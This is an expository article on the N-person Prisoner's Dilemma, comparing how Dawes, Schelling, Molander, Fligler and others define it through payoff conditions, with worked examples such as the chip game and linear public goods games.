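# The N-person Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of conflicts between individual and collective interests

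## From the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma to many players

The N-person Prisoner's Dilemma extends the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game that dates from 1950, to three or more players. Each player chooses between two actions, and the payoffs depend on the combination of choices. The first action gives a player a higher payoff than the second whatever the others do, yet every player is better off if all choose the second than if all choose the first. Social scientists use the game as a model of conflicts between individual and collective interests.

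In *Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980) gives an everyday example. During pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, the authorities ask residents to cycle or walk instead of driving. According to the model, each resident does better by driving, because one car adds next to nothing to the smog and a cyclist breathes the drivers' exhaust. But every resident would be better off if they all cycled than if they all drove.

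Game theorists call the two choices "cooperate" and "defect". In Eugene the cyclists cooperate and the drivers defect. These terms are not moral judgments. Firms that limit their output to keep prices high are cooperating with one another in this sense, though their customers would be better off if they defected. The same conflict arises outside traffic. Dawes finds it among soldiers in a large battle, where each is safer taking no chances but all face a rout if nobody takes any. He also finds it among wage earners, each of whom would lose money by limiting their pay demands and would barely affect inflation.

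### The two-player game

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story about two bank robbers. A prosecutor who cannot convict either of them without a confession separates them and makes both the same offer. In Dawes's version (*Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-Making*, 1974), a prisoner who confesses while the partner stays silent goes free, and the partner gets ten years. If both confess, both get five years, and if neither does, both get one year on a lesser charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the partner, and confessing counts as defecting.

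Stripped of the story, the game has four payoffs, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses the customary letters. R, the reward, goes to each player if both cooperate. P, the punishment, goes to each if both defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when

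T > R > P > S.

The numbers in the table below satisfy that ordering. They come from an experiment by Marwell and Schmitt that Dawes (1973) describes in *The Commons Dilemma Game*. The first figure in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 4, 4 (R, R) | 0, 6 (S, T) |
| **First player defects** | 6, 0 (T, S) | 2, 2 (P, P) |

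If the second player cooperates, the first gets 4 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting gives the first player more in both cases, so the first player doesn't need to guess what the second will do. A choice is dominant if it gives a player more than the alternative whatever the others do. The table is symmetrical, so defection is dominant for the second player too, and both players defect and get 2 each.

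When both players defect, neither can gain by switching to cooperation alone, since that player's payoff would drop from 2 to 0. An outcome from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice is an equilibrium, or in full a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game, because in every other outcome a player who cooperates can gain by defecting, moving from 4 to 6 if the other cooperates and from 0 to 2 if the other defects.

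Both players would rather have 4 than 2, so mutual defection is a deficient equilibrium, meaning that there is another possible outcome that every player prefers. The players can reach that outcome only if both cooperate, even though each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

In economics, an externality is the effect of one player's choice on the payoffs of others, such as the exhaust that a driver in Eugene leaves for everybody else to breathe. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, coined the word "internality" for the effect of a player's choice on that player's own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two have opposite signs, and the externality is larger. In the table, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 2 and lowers the other player's by 4.

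That way of putting it compares one person's gain with another person's loss. Dawes points out how hard this is in Eugene, where it would mean weighing a driver's convenience against harm to a cyclist's lungs. The ordering T > R > P > S avoids the difficulty because each player only has to rank his or her own four outcomes, and the argument for defection depends only on those rankings.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson defines a public good as a benefit that cannot feasibly be withheld from members of a group who did not pay for it. Clean air over a city and national defence are examples. A free rider enjoys such a benefit without helping to provide it, like a resident who drives on a day when most of the neighbours have left their cars at home. Defecting does not always mean free riding, however. When everybody drives, all the residents defect but none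 of them gets a free ride, because there is no clean air to enjoy.

### Why more players need a new definition

With three or more players, some of a player's opponents may cooperate while the rest defect. The four payoffs of the two-player game, T, R, P and S, do not cover these mixed cases, because each is defined for a single opponent who either cooperates or defects.

In Marwell and Schmitt's experiment, three players each played the game in the table above against both of the others at once, making the same choice in both games and receiving the average of the two payoffs. Each player's position was as follows.

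| What the other two do | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 6 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 2 | 4 |
| Both defect | 0 | 2 |

The top and bottom rows repeat the two-player game, but the middle row is new. It follows from how the experimenters designed this game and can't be derived from T > R > P > S.

In the standard notation, N is the number of players, and C(m) and D(m) are the payoffs to a cooperator and a defector when a total of m players cooperate. In the three-player game, C(1), C(2) and C(3) are 0, 2 and 4, while D(0), D(1) and D(2) are 2, 4 and 6. When N = 2, R is C(2), S is C(1), T is D(1) and P is D(0). A game with N players has 2N payoffs, so for a large group theorists usually give a formula or draw a pair of curves.

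Even this is a simplification, since it assumes that only the number of cooperators matters, not who they are. Schelling notes that if identities mattered, a player with n others in the game would face 2ⁿ possible situations. With ten others, that is 1,024 situations, compared with eleven if only the number of cooperators matters.

Few real situations fit a many-player version that simply keeps the four payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. In that version, everyone gets R if all cooperate and P if all defect, and in any mixture the cooperators get S and the defectors T. Defection is still dominant, and everyone still prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. But in Eugene, a single car on the road would leave every cyclist as badly off as if all but one of the residents were driving.

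Schelling identifies two questions that a definition must settle about the payoffs in between. One is whether a player always does better when more of the others cooperate. With two players, the ordering T > R > P > S implies T > P and R > S, so each player gains from the other's cooperation whatever he or she does. With more players, this need not hold. Dawes's 1974 paper includes a four-player game in which defection is dominant and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, but an extra cooperator does not always leave the others better off.

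Schelling's other question is whether a player prefers to defect however many of the others cooperate. In the two-player game there are only two levels of cooperation to check, and the ordering covers both. In a city there are as many levels as residents, and someone might prefer to drive when the roads are crowded but to cycle when the streets are almost free of cars. For that person driving is not a dominant choice, even though it is the better choice in most cases. Schelling's working definition requires a yes to both questions, but he calls it tentative. He thinks the exact definition matters little, because the dilemma is less distinct from similar games when there are many players than when there are two.

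The number of players also changes what they can do to one another. Dawes lists several ways in which the two-player game, especially when the same pair play it repeatedly, is a poor guide to large groups. In the two-player game, all the harm from a defection falls on one identifiable person, whereas a driver's exhaust spreads thinly over a whole town. The injured player also knows for certain who defected, while defectors in a crowd may be anonymous. Finally, a player can retaliate by defecting and harm only the person responsible, but a cyclist in Eugene who starts driving to get even with the drivers also harms the remaining cyclists.

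By 1740, David Hume had seen that cooperation is harder for many people than for two. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* reproduces, he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can see that the project will fail if he does not do his part. A thousand people could hardly manage it, because they would find it difficult to work out a plan together and each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

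### How the model developed

After Hume, John Stuart Mill and Vilfredo Pareto also anticipated the N-person dilemma. In 1848 Mill defended legal limits on working hours by arguing that all workers might gain from a nine-hour day, while each would still gain by working a tenth hour if most others did not. Pareto later stated the logic in general terms, but the passage, in the middle of a four-volume treatise, seems to have had little influence.

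The game originated at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to study military strategy. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times for pennies, to see whether they would settle on the equilibrium of mutual defection. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that the payoffs were unequal. Constant defection by both players would have earned one nothing and the other 50 cents, while constant cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They ended with 40 and 65 cents, well above the equilibrium payoffs but well short of those for full cooperation. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the equilibrium as a prediction of behaviour. Nash objected that a hundred plays between the same two people amount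 to one long game.

The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners a few months later, in a handout for psychologists at Stanford that Rasmusen (2005) dates to May 1950. Tucker titled it "A Two-Person Dilemma". The name "prisoner's dilemma" seems to have first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Luce and Raiffa.

Work on large groups began separately. Olson (1965) argued that achieving a group's common goal provides its members with a public good, so rational, self-interested members of a large group will not contribute to it voluntarily. Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) gave the best-known illustration of the conflict, a pasture open to all where each herdsman gains by adding cattle and together they ruin the grazing. Russell Hardin (1971), in *Collective action as an agreeable n-prisoners' dilemma*, joined the two lines of work by showing that Olson's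 problem is an n-player Prisoner's Dilemma for all but the smallest groups in Olson's classification.

By 1973, experimenters had tried versions with three or six players, but most used one fixed number of players and one fixed set of payoffs. That year, Hamburger, Schelling and Dawes each published a general treatment. According to Dawes, Hamburger proved that if C(m) and D(m) both rise linearly with the number of cooperators, the game is equivalent to one in which every player simultaneously plays a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the others, as Marwell and Schmitt's subjects did. Schelling drew the payoffs as a pair of curves and used their shapes to compare the dilemma with other either-or choices in which people affect one another. Dawes devised a game that keeps the same rules for any number of players and becomes an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma when there are two.

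Dawes's illustration has ten players. Each receives $20 for cooperating or $120 for defecting, and every defection brings a $120 fine that all ten share equally. A defector therefore collects an extra $100 and pays $12 of the fine, a net gain of $88 whatever the other nine do. Each player ends up with $20 if all ten cooperate but nothing if all ten defect, because the fines then cancel the winnings.

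## The payoff conditions that define the game

Dawes defines the game by two inequalities. Both assume that all N players have the same two choices and the same payoffs.

(1) D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1

(2) C(N) > D(0)

Condition (1) makes defection the dominant choice. When m of the other players cooperate, a player who defects receives D(m), while a player who cooperates raises the number of cooperators to m + 1 and receives C(m + 1). Defecting must give the higher payoff for every m from 0 to N − 1. Condition (2) means that each player gets more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.

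In any game that meets both conditions, universal defection is the only equilibrium, and it is deficient, as in the two-player game. Dawes calls these games social dilemmas, but other authors use the name for a wider class of games.

### The chip game

In Dawes's first example, three players each secretly put a blue or red poker chip in an envelope. A blue chip earns its owner $1 and doesn't affect the others. A red chip earns its owner $3, but the experimenter fines all three players $1 each for it. Choosing blue is cooperating and choosing red is defecting.

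If there are m blue chips, there are 3 − m red ones, and every player pays 3 − m dollars in fines. A cooperator ends up with 1 − (3 − m) = m − 2 dollars, and a defector with 3 − (3 − m) = m dollars.

| Blue chips (m) | Cooperator's payoff, C(m) | Defector's payoff, D(m) | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | −$1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| 3 | $1 | – | $3 |

Condition (1) compares each defector's payoff with the cooperator's payoff one row further down. D(0) is 0 and C(1) is −1, D(1) is 1 and C(2) is 0, and D(2) is 2 and C(3) is 1. Defecting pays $1 more in each case, so the condition holds. Defecting is also the only way to be sure of not losing money. Condition (2) holds because C(3), which is 1, is greater than D(0), which is 0.

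When there is one blue chip, each defector has $1 and the cooperator has −$1. If one defector switched to blue, there would be two blue chips and one fine fewer, so the switcher would get C(2), which is $0, and lose $1. It is easy to mistake this loss for $2 by comparing the two payoffs in the row for one blue chip.

This mistake can make a game look like a dilemma when it isn't one. Suppose that a red chip earned $1.50 instead of $3, with the same fines as before. Defectors would still end up with 50 cents more than cooperators in every mixed group. Yet a player who switched from red to blue would lose 50 cents in earnings and save $1 in fines, so cooperation would be the dominant choice.

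Dawes warns in the 1974 paper that D(m) must exceed C(m + 1), not merely C(m). Dawes's 1980 review nevertheless includes a graphical rule that the defectors' curve must lie above the cooperators' curve for its whole length. That rule works if the horizontal axis counts only the other players who cooperate, as in Schelling's diagrams, but it fails in the review because the axis there counts all the cooperators.

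Some authors deliberately compare the payoffs of defectors and cooperators within the same group. In *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2018) require defectors to do better than cooperators in any mixed group. Their definition therefore includes the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer secures a benefit for everybody, even though a player in that game does better to volunteer if nobody else will.

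### Two further conditions

Dawes lists two more conditions that most of these dilemmas satisfy but that the definition does not require.

(3) C(m + 1) > C(m) and D(m + 1) > D(m)

(4) (m + 1)C(m + 1) + (N − m − 1)D(m + 1) > mC(m) + (N − m)D(m)

Under condition (3), cooperators and defectors both do better when more people cooperate. Condition (4) requires the group's total payoff to rise with every additional cooperator. Its left side is the total with m + 1 cooperators, and its right side is the total with m. In the chip game, both payoffs and the total rise by $1 with each blue chip, so the game meets all four conditions.

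Condition (4) can also be read in terms of a single player who switches from defecting to cooperating. The switcher loses D(m) − C(m + 1), and the total payoff rises only if the other players together gain more than that. In the chip game, the switcher loses $1 and the other two gain $1 each.

Condition (4) is the only one of the four that adds up different people's payoffs, so it makes sense only if those payoffs share a common unit. Schelling is willing to add up the time people lose waiting in line, but gives rubella as a case where the total is of little interest. He writes that the illness can be a welcome relief, a barely noticed nuisance, or a horror, depending on who catches it.

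When it makes sense to add up the players' payoffs, condition (4) implies condition (2). The group total is N × D(0) when nobody cooperates and N × C(N) when everyone does. By condition (4), each additional cooperator raises the total, so N × C(N) is greater than N × D(0). Dividing by N gives C(N) > D(0), which is condition (2).

With two players, conditions (1) and (2) amount to the ordering T > R > P > S, which already implies condition (3). With three or more players, (1) and (2) can hold while (3) or (4) fails, and neither (3) nor (4) implies the other. Two variants of the chip game show this. In the bonus version, the experimenter pays an extra $2 to a player who holds the only red chip. In the transfer version, there is no bonus, but when two players choose blue, each pays $2 to the one who chose red.

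| Game | C(1), C(2), C(3) | D(0), D(1), D(2) | Group total for m = 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip game | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Bonus version | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 4 | 0, 1, 4, 3 |
| Transfer version | −1, −2, 1 | 0, 1, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

In all three games, defection is dominant, and everyone gets $1 if all cooperate and nothing if all defect. In the bonus version, both payoffs still rise with the number of blue chips. But if the last defector switches to blue, that player loses $3 while the other two gain only $1 each, so the total falls from $4 to $3 and condition (4) fails. According to the interpretation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hardin's pasture also fails condition (4), because the herdsmen as a group do best if some of them use it.

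The transfer version has the same totals as the chip game, so condition (4) holds. Condition (3) fails because a lone cooperator loses $1, but would lose $2 if a second player also cooperated.

Condition (4) can fail even with two players. The bank robbers serve ten years in total if both confess, ten if only one confesses, and two if neither does. If each year in prison counts as a loss of one, the total payoff does not improve when only one robber stays silent, but it does when both do.

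In two-player notation, condition (4) means that T + S > 2P and 2R > T + S. Rapoport and Chammah, who wrote a standard book on the Prisoner's Dilemma, include 2R > T + S in their definition. Without it, two players who meet repeatedly could do better by taking turns to defect than by always cooperating. They could also do better in a single game if one defected and they then split the winnings. Dawes considers neither possibility and so omits the inequality, but he says in a note that it would be enough to guarantee condition (4). This is a mistake, because the bank robbers' payoffs satisfy the inequality but still fail condition (4), as their T + S equals 2P.

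### How other definitions compare

Schelling's definition has four parts. Three are familiar: the players have the same choices and payoffs, defection is dominant, and each player does better the more of the others cooperate. The fourth is that, for some number k greater than 1, cooperators are better off than under universal defection if and only if there are at least k of them.

The part of Schelling's definition about k follows from the conditions above. By condition (1), C(1) is less than D(0), so a lone cooperator is worse off than under universal defection. By condition (3), C(m) rises as more players cooperate. By condition (2), C(N) is greater than D(0), so C(m) must pass D(0) at some point, and k is the number of cooperators at which it does. In the chip game k is 3. Schelling's definition is therefore equivalent to conditions (1), (2) and (3), except that he lets the payoff curves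 level off, so condition (3) may hold with ties. He leaves condition (4) open, and some of his curves give the highest total payoff when part of the group defects.

The encyclopedia takes a stricter definition from Molander (1992), *The Prevalence of Free Riding*, an article about whether cooperation can emerge spontaneously among many players. Molander requires conditions (1), (3) and (4). Condition (2) follows from (4).

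The encyclopedia instead attributes the general preference for universal cooperation to the rule that payoffs rise with the number of cooperators, but that rule is not enough to guarantee the preference. If a red chip in the chip game earned $5 instead of $3, both payoffs would still rise with each additional blue chip, and defection would still be dominant. But everyone would get $2 if all three players chose red and only $1 if all three chose blue.

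The encyclopedia calls games that meet Molander's conditions severe Prisoner's Dilemmas and also defines a mild version. In the mild version, payoffs never fall as more people cooperate, and they rise over at least part of the range. Defecting never yields less than cooperating, and it yields more over at least part of the range. Condition (2) is unchanged. The mild version covers cases where one more cooperator sometimes makes no difference, such as a pasture so overgrazed that another cow does no further damage.

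Allowing ties, however, weakens the prediction that everyone will defect. If T equals R, a player facing a cooperator gets the same from defecting as from cooperating. Neither of two cooperators can then gain by defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium too. This contradicts the encyclopedia's claim that mutual defection remains the only equilibrium in a two-player game with ties.

Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, gives a much more demanding definition. He considers cases where budgets, regulations or other outside constraints take away some players' freedom to choose. He requires that, however those players' choices are fixed, the remaining players face a Prisoner's Dilemma among themselves, even if only two are left. In a game with two choices, any pair of defectors must then gain by switching to cooperation together, so C(m + 2) > D(m) for every m from 0 to N − 2.

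The chip game fails this test. If the third player has a blue chip, the other two get $1 each whether they both choose red or both choose blue. If the third player has a red chip, the other two get nothing either way. For the Eugene example to pass, two drivers who left their cars at home would have to gain from the cleaner air even if every other resident kept driving. Fligler's requirement suits small groups in which each player has a large effect on the others, but it excludes most of the cases that led people to study the game.

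The three small games show how the definitions differ.

| Definition | Conditions | Chip game | Bonus version | Transfer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawes | (1) and (2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schelling | (1), (2) and (3), with ties allowed in (3) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Molander | (1), (3) and (4) | Yes | No | No |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mild version | (2), plus (1) and (3) with ties allowed in both | Yes | Yes | No |
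| Fligler | (1), plus a gain for any two defectors who switch together | No | No | No |

Conditions (1) and (2) are enough to create the dilemma, but condition (4) matters for anyone who wants to address it. If condition (4) holds, each additional cooperator raises the group's total payoff, so the total is highest when everyone cooperates. If it fails, a policy that gets everyone to cooperate may produce more cooperation than is best for the group. Dawes thought that conditions (3) and (4) both seemed to hold in almost all real dilemmas, but the pasture example suggests that he was too optimistic about condition (4).

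### Three descriptions of the same game

In the chip game, each additional cooperator adds $1 to everyone else's payoff, whether they cooperate or defect, so the graphs of C(m) and D(m) are parallel straight lines. Hamburger and Dawes showed that any dilemma of this kind can also be described as a game of fines or as a set of two-player games.

The game of fines is a general form of the chip game. Every player receives a basic payment of C(N), and a defector receives an extra d. For each defection, all N players split a fine of d + L equally. Since the defector gains d, the group's net loss from each defection is L, which is greater than zero. In the chip game, the basic payment is $1, d is $2, and the fine is $3, so L is $1.

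With m cooperators there are N − m defectors, and each player pays N − m shares of (d + L)/N. The payoffs are

C(m) = C(N) − (N − m)(d + L)/N

D(m) = C(N) + d − (N − m)(d + L)/N.

A player who defects instead of cooperating gains d and pays one more share of a fine, so

D(m) − C(m + 1) = d − (d + L)/N.

This is positive if Nd > d + L. Subtracting d from both sides and dividing by N − 1 gives

d > L/(N − 1),

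and condition (1) holds exactly when this is true. It is a very weak requirement in all but the smallest groups. In the ten-player game with a $100 gain and a $120 fine, L is $20, so d needs to be greater than only $20/9, or about $2.22. If just two people played with the same net loss, d would have to be more than $20.

If everyone defects, each player has C(N) + d − (d + L) = C(N) − L, which is less than C(N), so condition (2) holds. Each additional cooperator saves every other player (d + L)/N, so condition (3) holds, and raises the group total by L, so condition (4) holds.

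The formulas also show that the payoff lines are straight and parallel. Both have a slope of (d + L)/N, which we can call b, and the defectors' line lies d above the cooperators' line. Starting from the graph instead, one can read off b, d and C(N), and work out the net loss as L = Nb − d. Two parallel lines form a dilemma if

b < d < Nb.

The left-hand inequality is condition (1) and the right-hand one is condition (2). The gain from defecting must be larger than the defector's own share of the harm but smaller than the harm to the whole group.

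In the remaining description, every player plays a two-player game against all N − 1 others at once, as in Marwell and Schmitt's experiment, but adds up the results instead of averaging them. Suppose that j of the others cooperate. A cooperator gets R from each of those j players and S from each of the rest, while a defector gets T and P:

cooperating pays jR + (N − 1 − j)S

defecting pays jT + (N − 1 − j)P.

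Each additional cooperator among the others adds R − S to a cooperator's payoff and T − P to a defector's, whatever the value of j. Both payoff lines are therefore straight, and they are parallel if R − S = T − P. This condition is equivalent to T − R = P − S, which means a player gains the same amount by defecting whether the other player cooperates or defects.

A two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with this property is called separable, because each choice can be treated as two separate payments, one to the chooser and one to the other player. In Dawes's example, T is 9, R is 6, P is 3 and S is 0. Cooperating means the experimenter gives the other player 6, and defecting means taking 3 for oneself. Two cooperators get 6 each, and two defectors get 3 each. If one cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets 6 + 3 = 9 and the cooperator gets nothing. If T were anything other than 9, the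 payoffs could not be split this way.

The payoffs of the two-player game can be derived from the parallel lines by taking the cases where all of a player's opponents make the same choice. A defector facing N − 1 cooperators gets T from each of them, so T = D(N − 1)/(N − 1). Similarly, R = C(N)/(N − 1), P = D(0)/(N − 1) and S = C(1)/(N − 1). Condition (1) then gives T > R and P > S, and condition (2) gives R > P, so the two-player game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever the N-person game is. For the chip game, these are the payoffs in dollars.

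| | Second player chooses blue | Second player chooses red |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses blue** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.50, 1.00 |
| **First player chooses red** | 1.00, −0.50 | 0, 0 |

A player with the only red chip gets $1 from each of two opponents, for a total of $2, as in the original game. A cooperator facing one blue and one red chip gains 50 cents from one opponent and loses 50 cents to the other, so the cooperator breaks even, also as in the original game.

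Marwell and Schmitt's three-player experiment belongs to the same family. Dawes describes it as a game that pays each player 4 for cooperating and 8 for defecting, and fines the group 6 for each defection. Its payoffs are those of the chip game, doubled and then raised by 2.

Games in this family can look very different from one another. In the 1980 review, Dawes calls the chip game a "take some" game, because a defector profits from fines that the others help to pay, and compares it to the decision to pollute. In a five-player "give some" game, each player either keeps $8 or has the experimenter give $3 to each of the other four, so each has $12 if all give and $8 if all keep. This game can also be described in "take some" terms. The payoffs would be identical if every player received $12, defectors received an extra $11 and the group paid a $15 fine for each defection. Whether people behave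 differently when the same payoffs are presented in a different form is an empirical question, which Dawes thought might interest propagandists, at least.

If the payoff lines are straight but not parallel, the game still breaks down into two-player games, but they are not separable. If the lines are curved, it cannot be broken down at all. The bonus version of the chip game is an example, because the first cooperator raises a defector's payoff by $1 and the second by $3, whereas in a set of two-player games both would have to add the same amount. The best-known Prisoner's Dilemma, with the bank robbers, is not separable because confessing saves a robber one year if the partner stays silent and five years if the partner confesses.

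### The linear public goods game

The "give some" game resembles a decision about whether to contribute to a public good. Experimenters usually study that decision with the linear public goods game, in which each of N players starts with an amount c and either keeps it or puts it into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by r and divides it equally among all N players, including those who put nothing in. With m contributors,

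C(m) = rcm/N

D(m) = c + rcm/N.

Suppose four players have $10 each and the multiplier is 2. If one player contributes $10, it becomes $20 in the pool, which is split equally so that each player gets $5. The contributor loses $5 overall, while the other three gain $5 each. If all four contribute, they each finish with $20, and if nobody does, they each keep their $10.

The multiplier has to lie within certain bounds for this to be a dilemma. A player who keeps the money instead of contributing gains

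D(m) − C(m + 1) = c − rc/N = c(1 − r/N).

This is positive if r is less than N, so condition (1) holds when r < N. If everybody contributes, each player has rc, and if nobody does, each has c, so condition (2) holds when r > 1. Together, the bounds are

1 < r < N.

Within these bounds, conditions (3) and (4) also hold, because each contribution raises every other player's payoff by rc/N and adds c(r − 1) to the group total.

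Each player gets back r/N dollars for each dollar contributed to the pool, a ratio experimenters call the marginal per capita return. It must be less than 1, so that a player loses money by contributing, and greater than 1/N, so that the group as a whole gains. With four players and a multiplier of 2, the return is 50 cents per dollar.

These are the bounds for parallel lines in another form. The gain from defecting, d, is the amount the player keeps, c. The slope b is rc/N, so b < d < Nb becomes r/N < 1 < r. The chip game is also a public goods game, in which each player can contribute $2 and the multiplier is 1.5. Its payoffs leave out the $2 everyone starts with. A blue chip costs its owner $2 and adds $3 to the pool, $1 for each player.

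Hilbe and colleagues use the same bounds, and Fligler presents them as standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry instead requires a multiplier greater than 2 and less than N times the starting amount. Its lower limit is too high because the entry counts the cost of contributing twice. It credits non-contributors with the money they kept and also deducts the same amount from the payoff of contributors, who have already handed it over. A minimum of 2 would exclude the chip game, which meets all four conditions with a multiplier of 1.5.

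The upper limit is right only if each player starts with one unit of money. With four players who have $10 each, the entry would allow any multiplier below 40. But with a multiplier of 5, a player who put in $10 would get $12.50 back, so contributing would be the dominant choice.

Fligler's definition of the dilemma requires a higher minimum multiplier, r, than the standard definition. When two players contribute together, each gets back 2r/N dollars for every dollar they put in. For any pair to gain by contributing, r must exceed N/2, so a group of a hundred would need a multiplier of more than 50.

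## The assumptions about the players and their choices

Conditions (1) and (2) describe payoffs. To conclude that real people will defect, theorists also make assumptions about who is playing and how they choose, but the argument depends on only some of them.

| Assumption | What it rules out | Does the argument for defection need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each player has two choices | Partial contributions, or staying out of the game | No, if contributing nothing is still dominant |
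| The players are identical, and only the number of cooperators matters | A member who gains more, or does more harm, than the rest | No, if defection is dominant for each player separately |
| The payoffs include everything a player cares about | Other motives, such as conscience | Yes |
| The players know their own payoffs | Cooperating by mistake | Yes |
| The players choose independently | A choice that affects the others' choices, or is evidence of them | Yes |
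| They play one round | Later rewards and punishments | Yes |
| They cannot make enforceable agreements | Contracts with penalties | Yes |

### Two choices

Few real choices are simply between cooperating and defecting. During a pollution alert, a resident of Eugene might drive to work but walk to the shops. Dawes notes in the 1974 paper that a social dilemma can have more than two options, although most formal work allows only two.

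*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) describes a linear public goods game in which each player has a dollar and can contribute any whole number of cents. With four players and a multiplier of 2, a player loses half a cent on every cent contributed, so contributing nothing is still the dominant choice. But players can now compromise by contributing part of their dollar. If they all contribute 50 cents, each finishes with $1.50, compared with $1 if nobody contributes and $2 if everybody contributes everything.

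This result depends on every cent having the same return. If early contributions return more than later ones, a player might gain by giving a little but not by giving a lot, and then contributing nothing is not a dominant strategy.

Extra options can also remove the dominant choice while leaving the dilemma in place. Capraro and Halpern give the example of price competition, where the firm with the lowest price makes the only sale and firms that tie for lowest share the proceeds. Suppose three firms with no costs can each charge any whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If they all charge $100, they get about $33 each. But a firm that cuts its price to $99 gets the whole $99. Each of the others would then gain by charging $98, and so on down to $2. The only equilibrium is for all three to charge $2, which earns them about 67 cents each. Yet $2 is not a dominant choice, because a firm whose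 rivals both charge $100 would earn more by charging $99. A firm therefore has to predict its rivals' prices to choose its own, whereas a player with a dominant choice doesn't need to predict what others will do.

An option to withdraw changes the game more. Suppose that in the two-player game with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, both players get 3 if either withdraws. Defecting is still the best reply to a cooperator, but the best reply to a defector is now to withdraw and get 3 instead of 2, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that taking part makes sense only if one expects the other player to cooperate. If both players withdraw, neither can gain by coming back alone, so they may stay at 3 each when they could have had 4. The residents of a smoggy town rarely have this option, because they cannot easily avoid breathing its air.

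### Identical players

The notation C(m) and D(m) makes sense only if all the players have the same payoffs and it doesn't matter which of them cooperate. But in Eugene, an old van may produce more smog than a new car, and a resident with asthma suffers more from both than other residents do.

The argument for defection holds even when the players have different payoffs, as they did in the game that Flood and Dresher tried out in 1950. Each player compares only their own payoffs, so defecting only has to be better for each of them against every combination of the others' choices. But some players may differ so much from the rest that condition (1) or condition (2) fails for them.

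Olson shows how condition (1) can fail, using a group of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. Each owner's rebate is proportional to the value of their property. Suppose a campaign would cost $10,000 and win rebates worth $40,000 in total. Someone who owns half of the property would get $20,000 back, and so would gain $10,000 even by paying for the whole campaign. Someone who owns a twentieth would get only $2,000 and would not pay for it alone. In general, a member gains by paying alone if

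F > C/V,

where F is the member's share of the benefit, C is the total cost and V is the total benefit. Here C/V is one quarter.

Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member would be better off providing the collective good alone than going without it. Defecting is not dominant for that member, because providing the good is better if nobody else will. A privileged group is therefore not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Olson presumes that it will get at least some of the good. He does not think this is certain, because if several members could each provide the good alone, they might all wait for someone else to do so.

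Even when the large owner pays, the group gets less lobbying than would be best for it. Suppose each extra dollar spent on the campaign brings in less than the one before. The large owner receives 50 cents of every dollar in rebates, so he stops spending once an extra dollar would bring in less than $2 for the group. The group would gain from further spending until an extra dollar brought in only $1. The owner of a twentieth of the property receives 5 cents of every dollar in rebates, so he would contribute only if an extra dollar brought in more than $20. The large owner has already used up any opportunities that good, so the small owner pays nothing.

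Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he says he intends no moral judgment. He suggests it could help explain why large countries bear a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. He also concedes that his simple version exaggerates the effect, because a member who has already spent heavily becomes more reluctant to spend again, while the free riders, now better off, may be willing to pay for a little more.

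Condition (2) can fail for a heavy polluter. Suppose that in the chip game the third player's red chip earns $10 instead of $3 and costs each of the three players $4 in fines instead of $1. Everything else stays the same.

| Choices | First and second players, each | Third player |
|---|---|---|
| All choose blue | $1 | $1 |
| Only the third chooses red | −$3 | $6 |
| Only the first and second choose red | $1 | −$1 |
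| All choose red | −$3 | $4 |

Red is still the dominant choice for everybody, paying the first two players $1 more than blue and the third $5 more. But only the first two would prefer everyone choosing blue to everyone choosing red. The third would lose $3, and so has no reason to support a rule that makes everyone choose blue.

The group's total would still rise from −$2 to $3 if all three switched to blue, so the first two players could afford to compensate the third. If they each paid the third player $2, they would each end up with −$1 instead of −$3, and the third player would have $5 instead of $4. All three would be better off, provided they could rely on one another to keep the bargain.

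### Payoffs and utilities

The sums of money in the chip game predict what people will do only if money is all they care about. In the 1980 review, Dawes distinguishes external payoffs, such as money or security, from people's utilities, which reflect everything that influences their choices. Many people would not rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it. Some give money to public television although they know their donation makes no difference, and some couples who would like a large family have a small one because they think it wrong to have many children. All these people choose a smaller payoff over a larger one, so a situation that is a dilemma in terms of payoffs may not be one in terms of their utilities.

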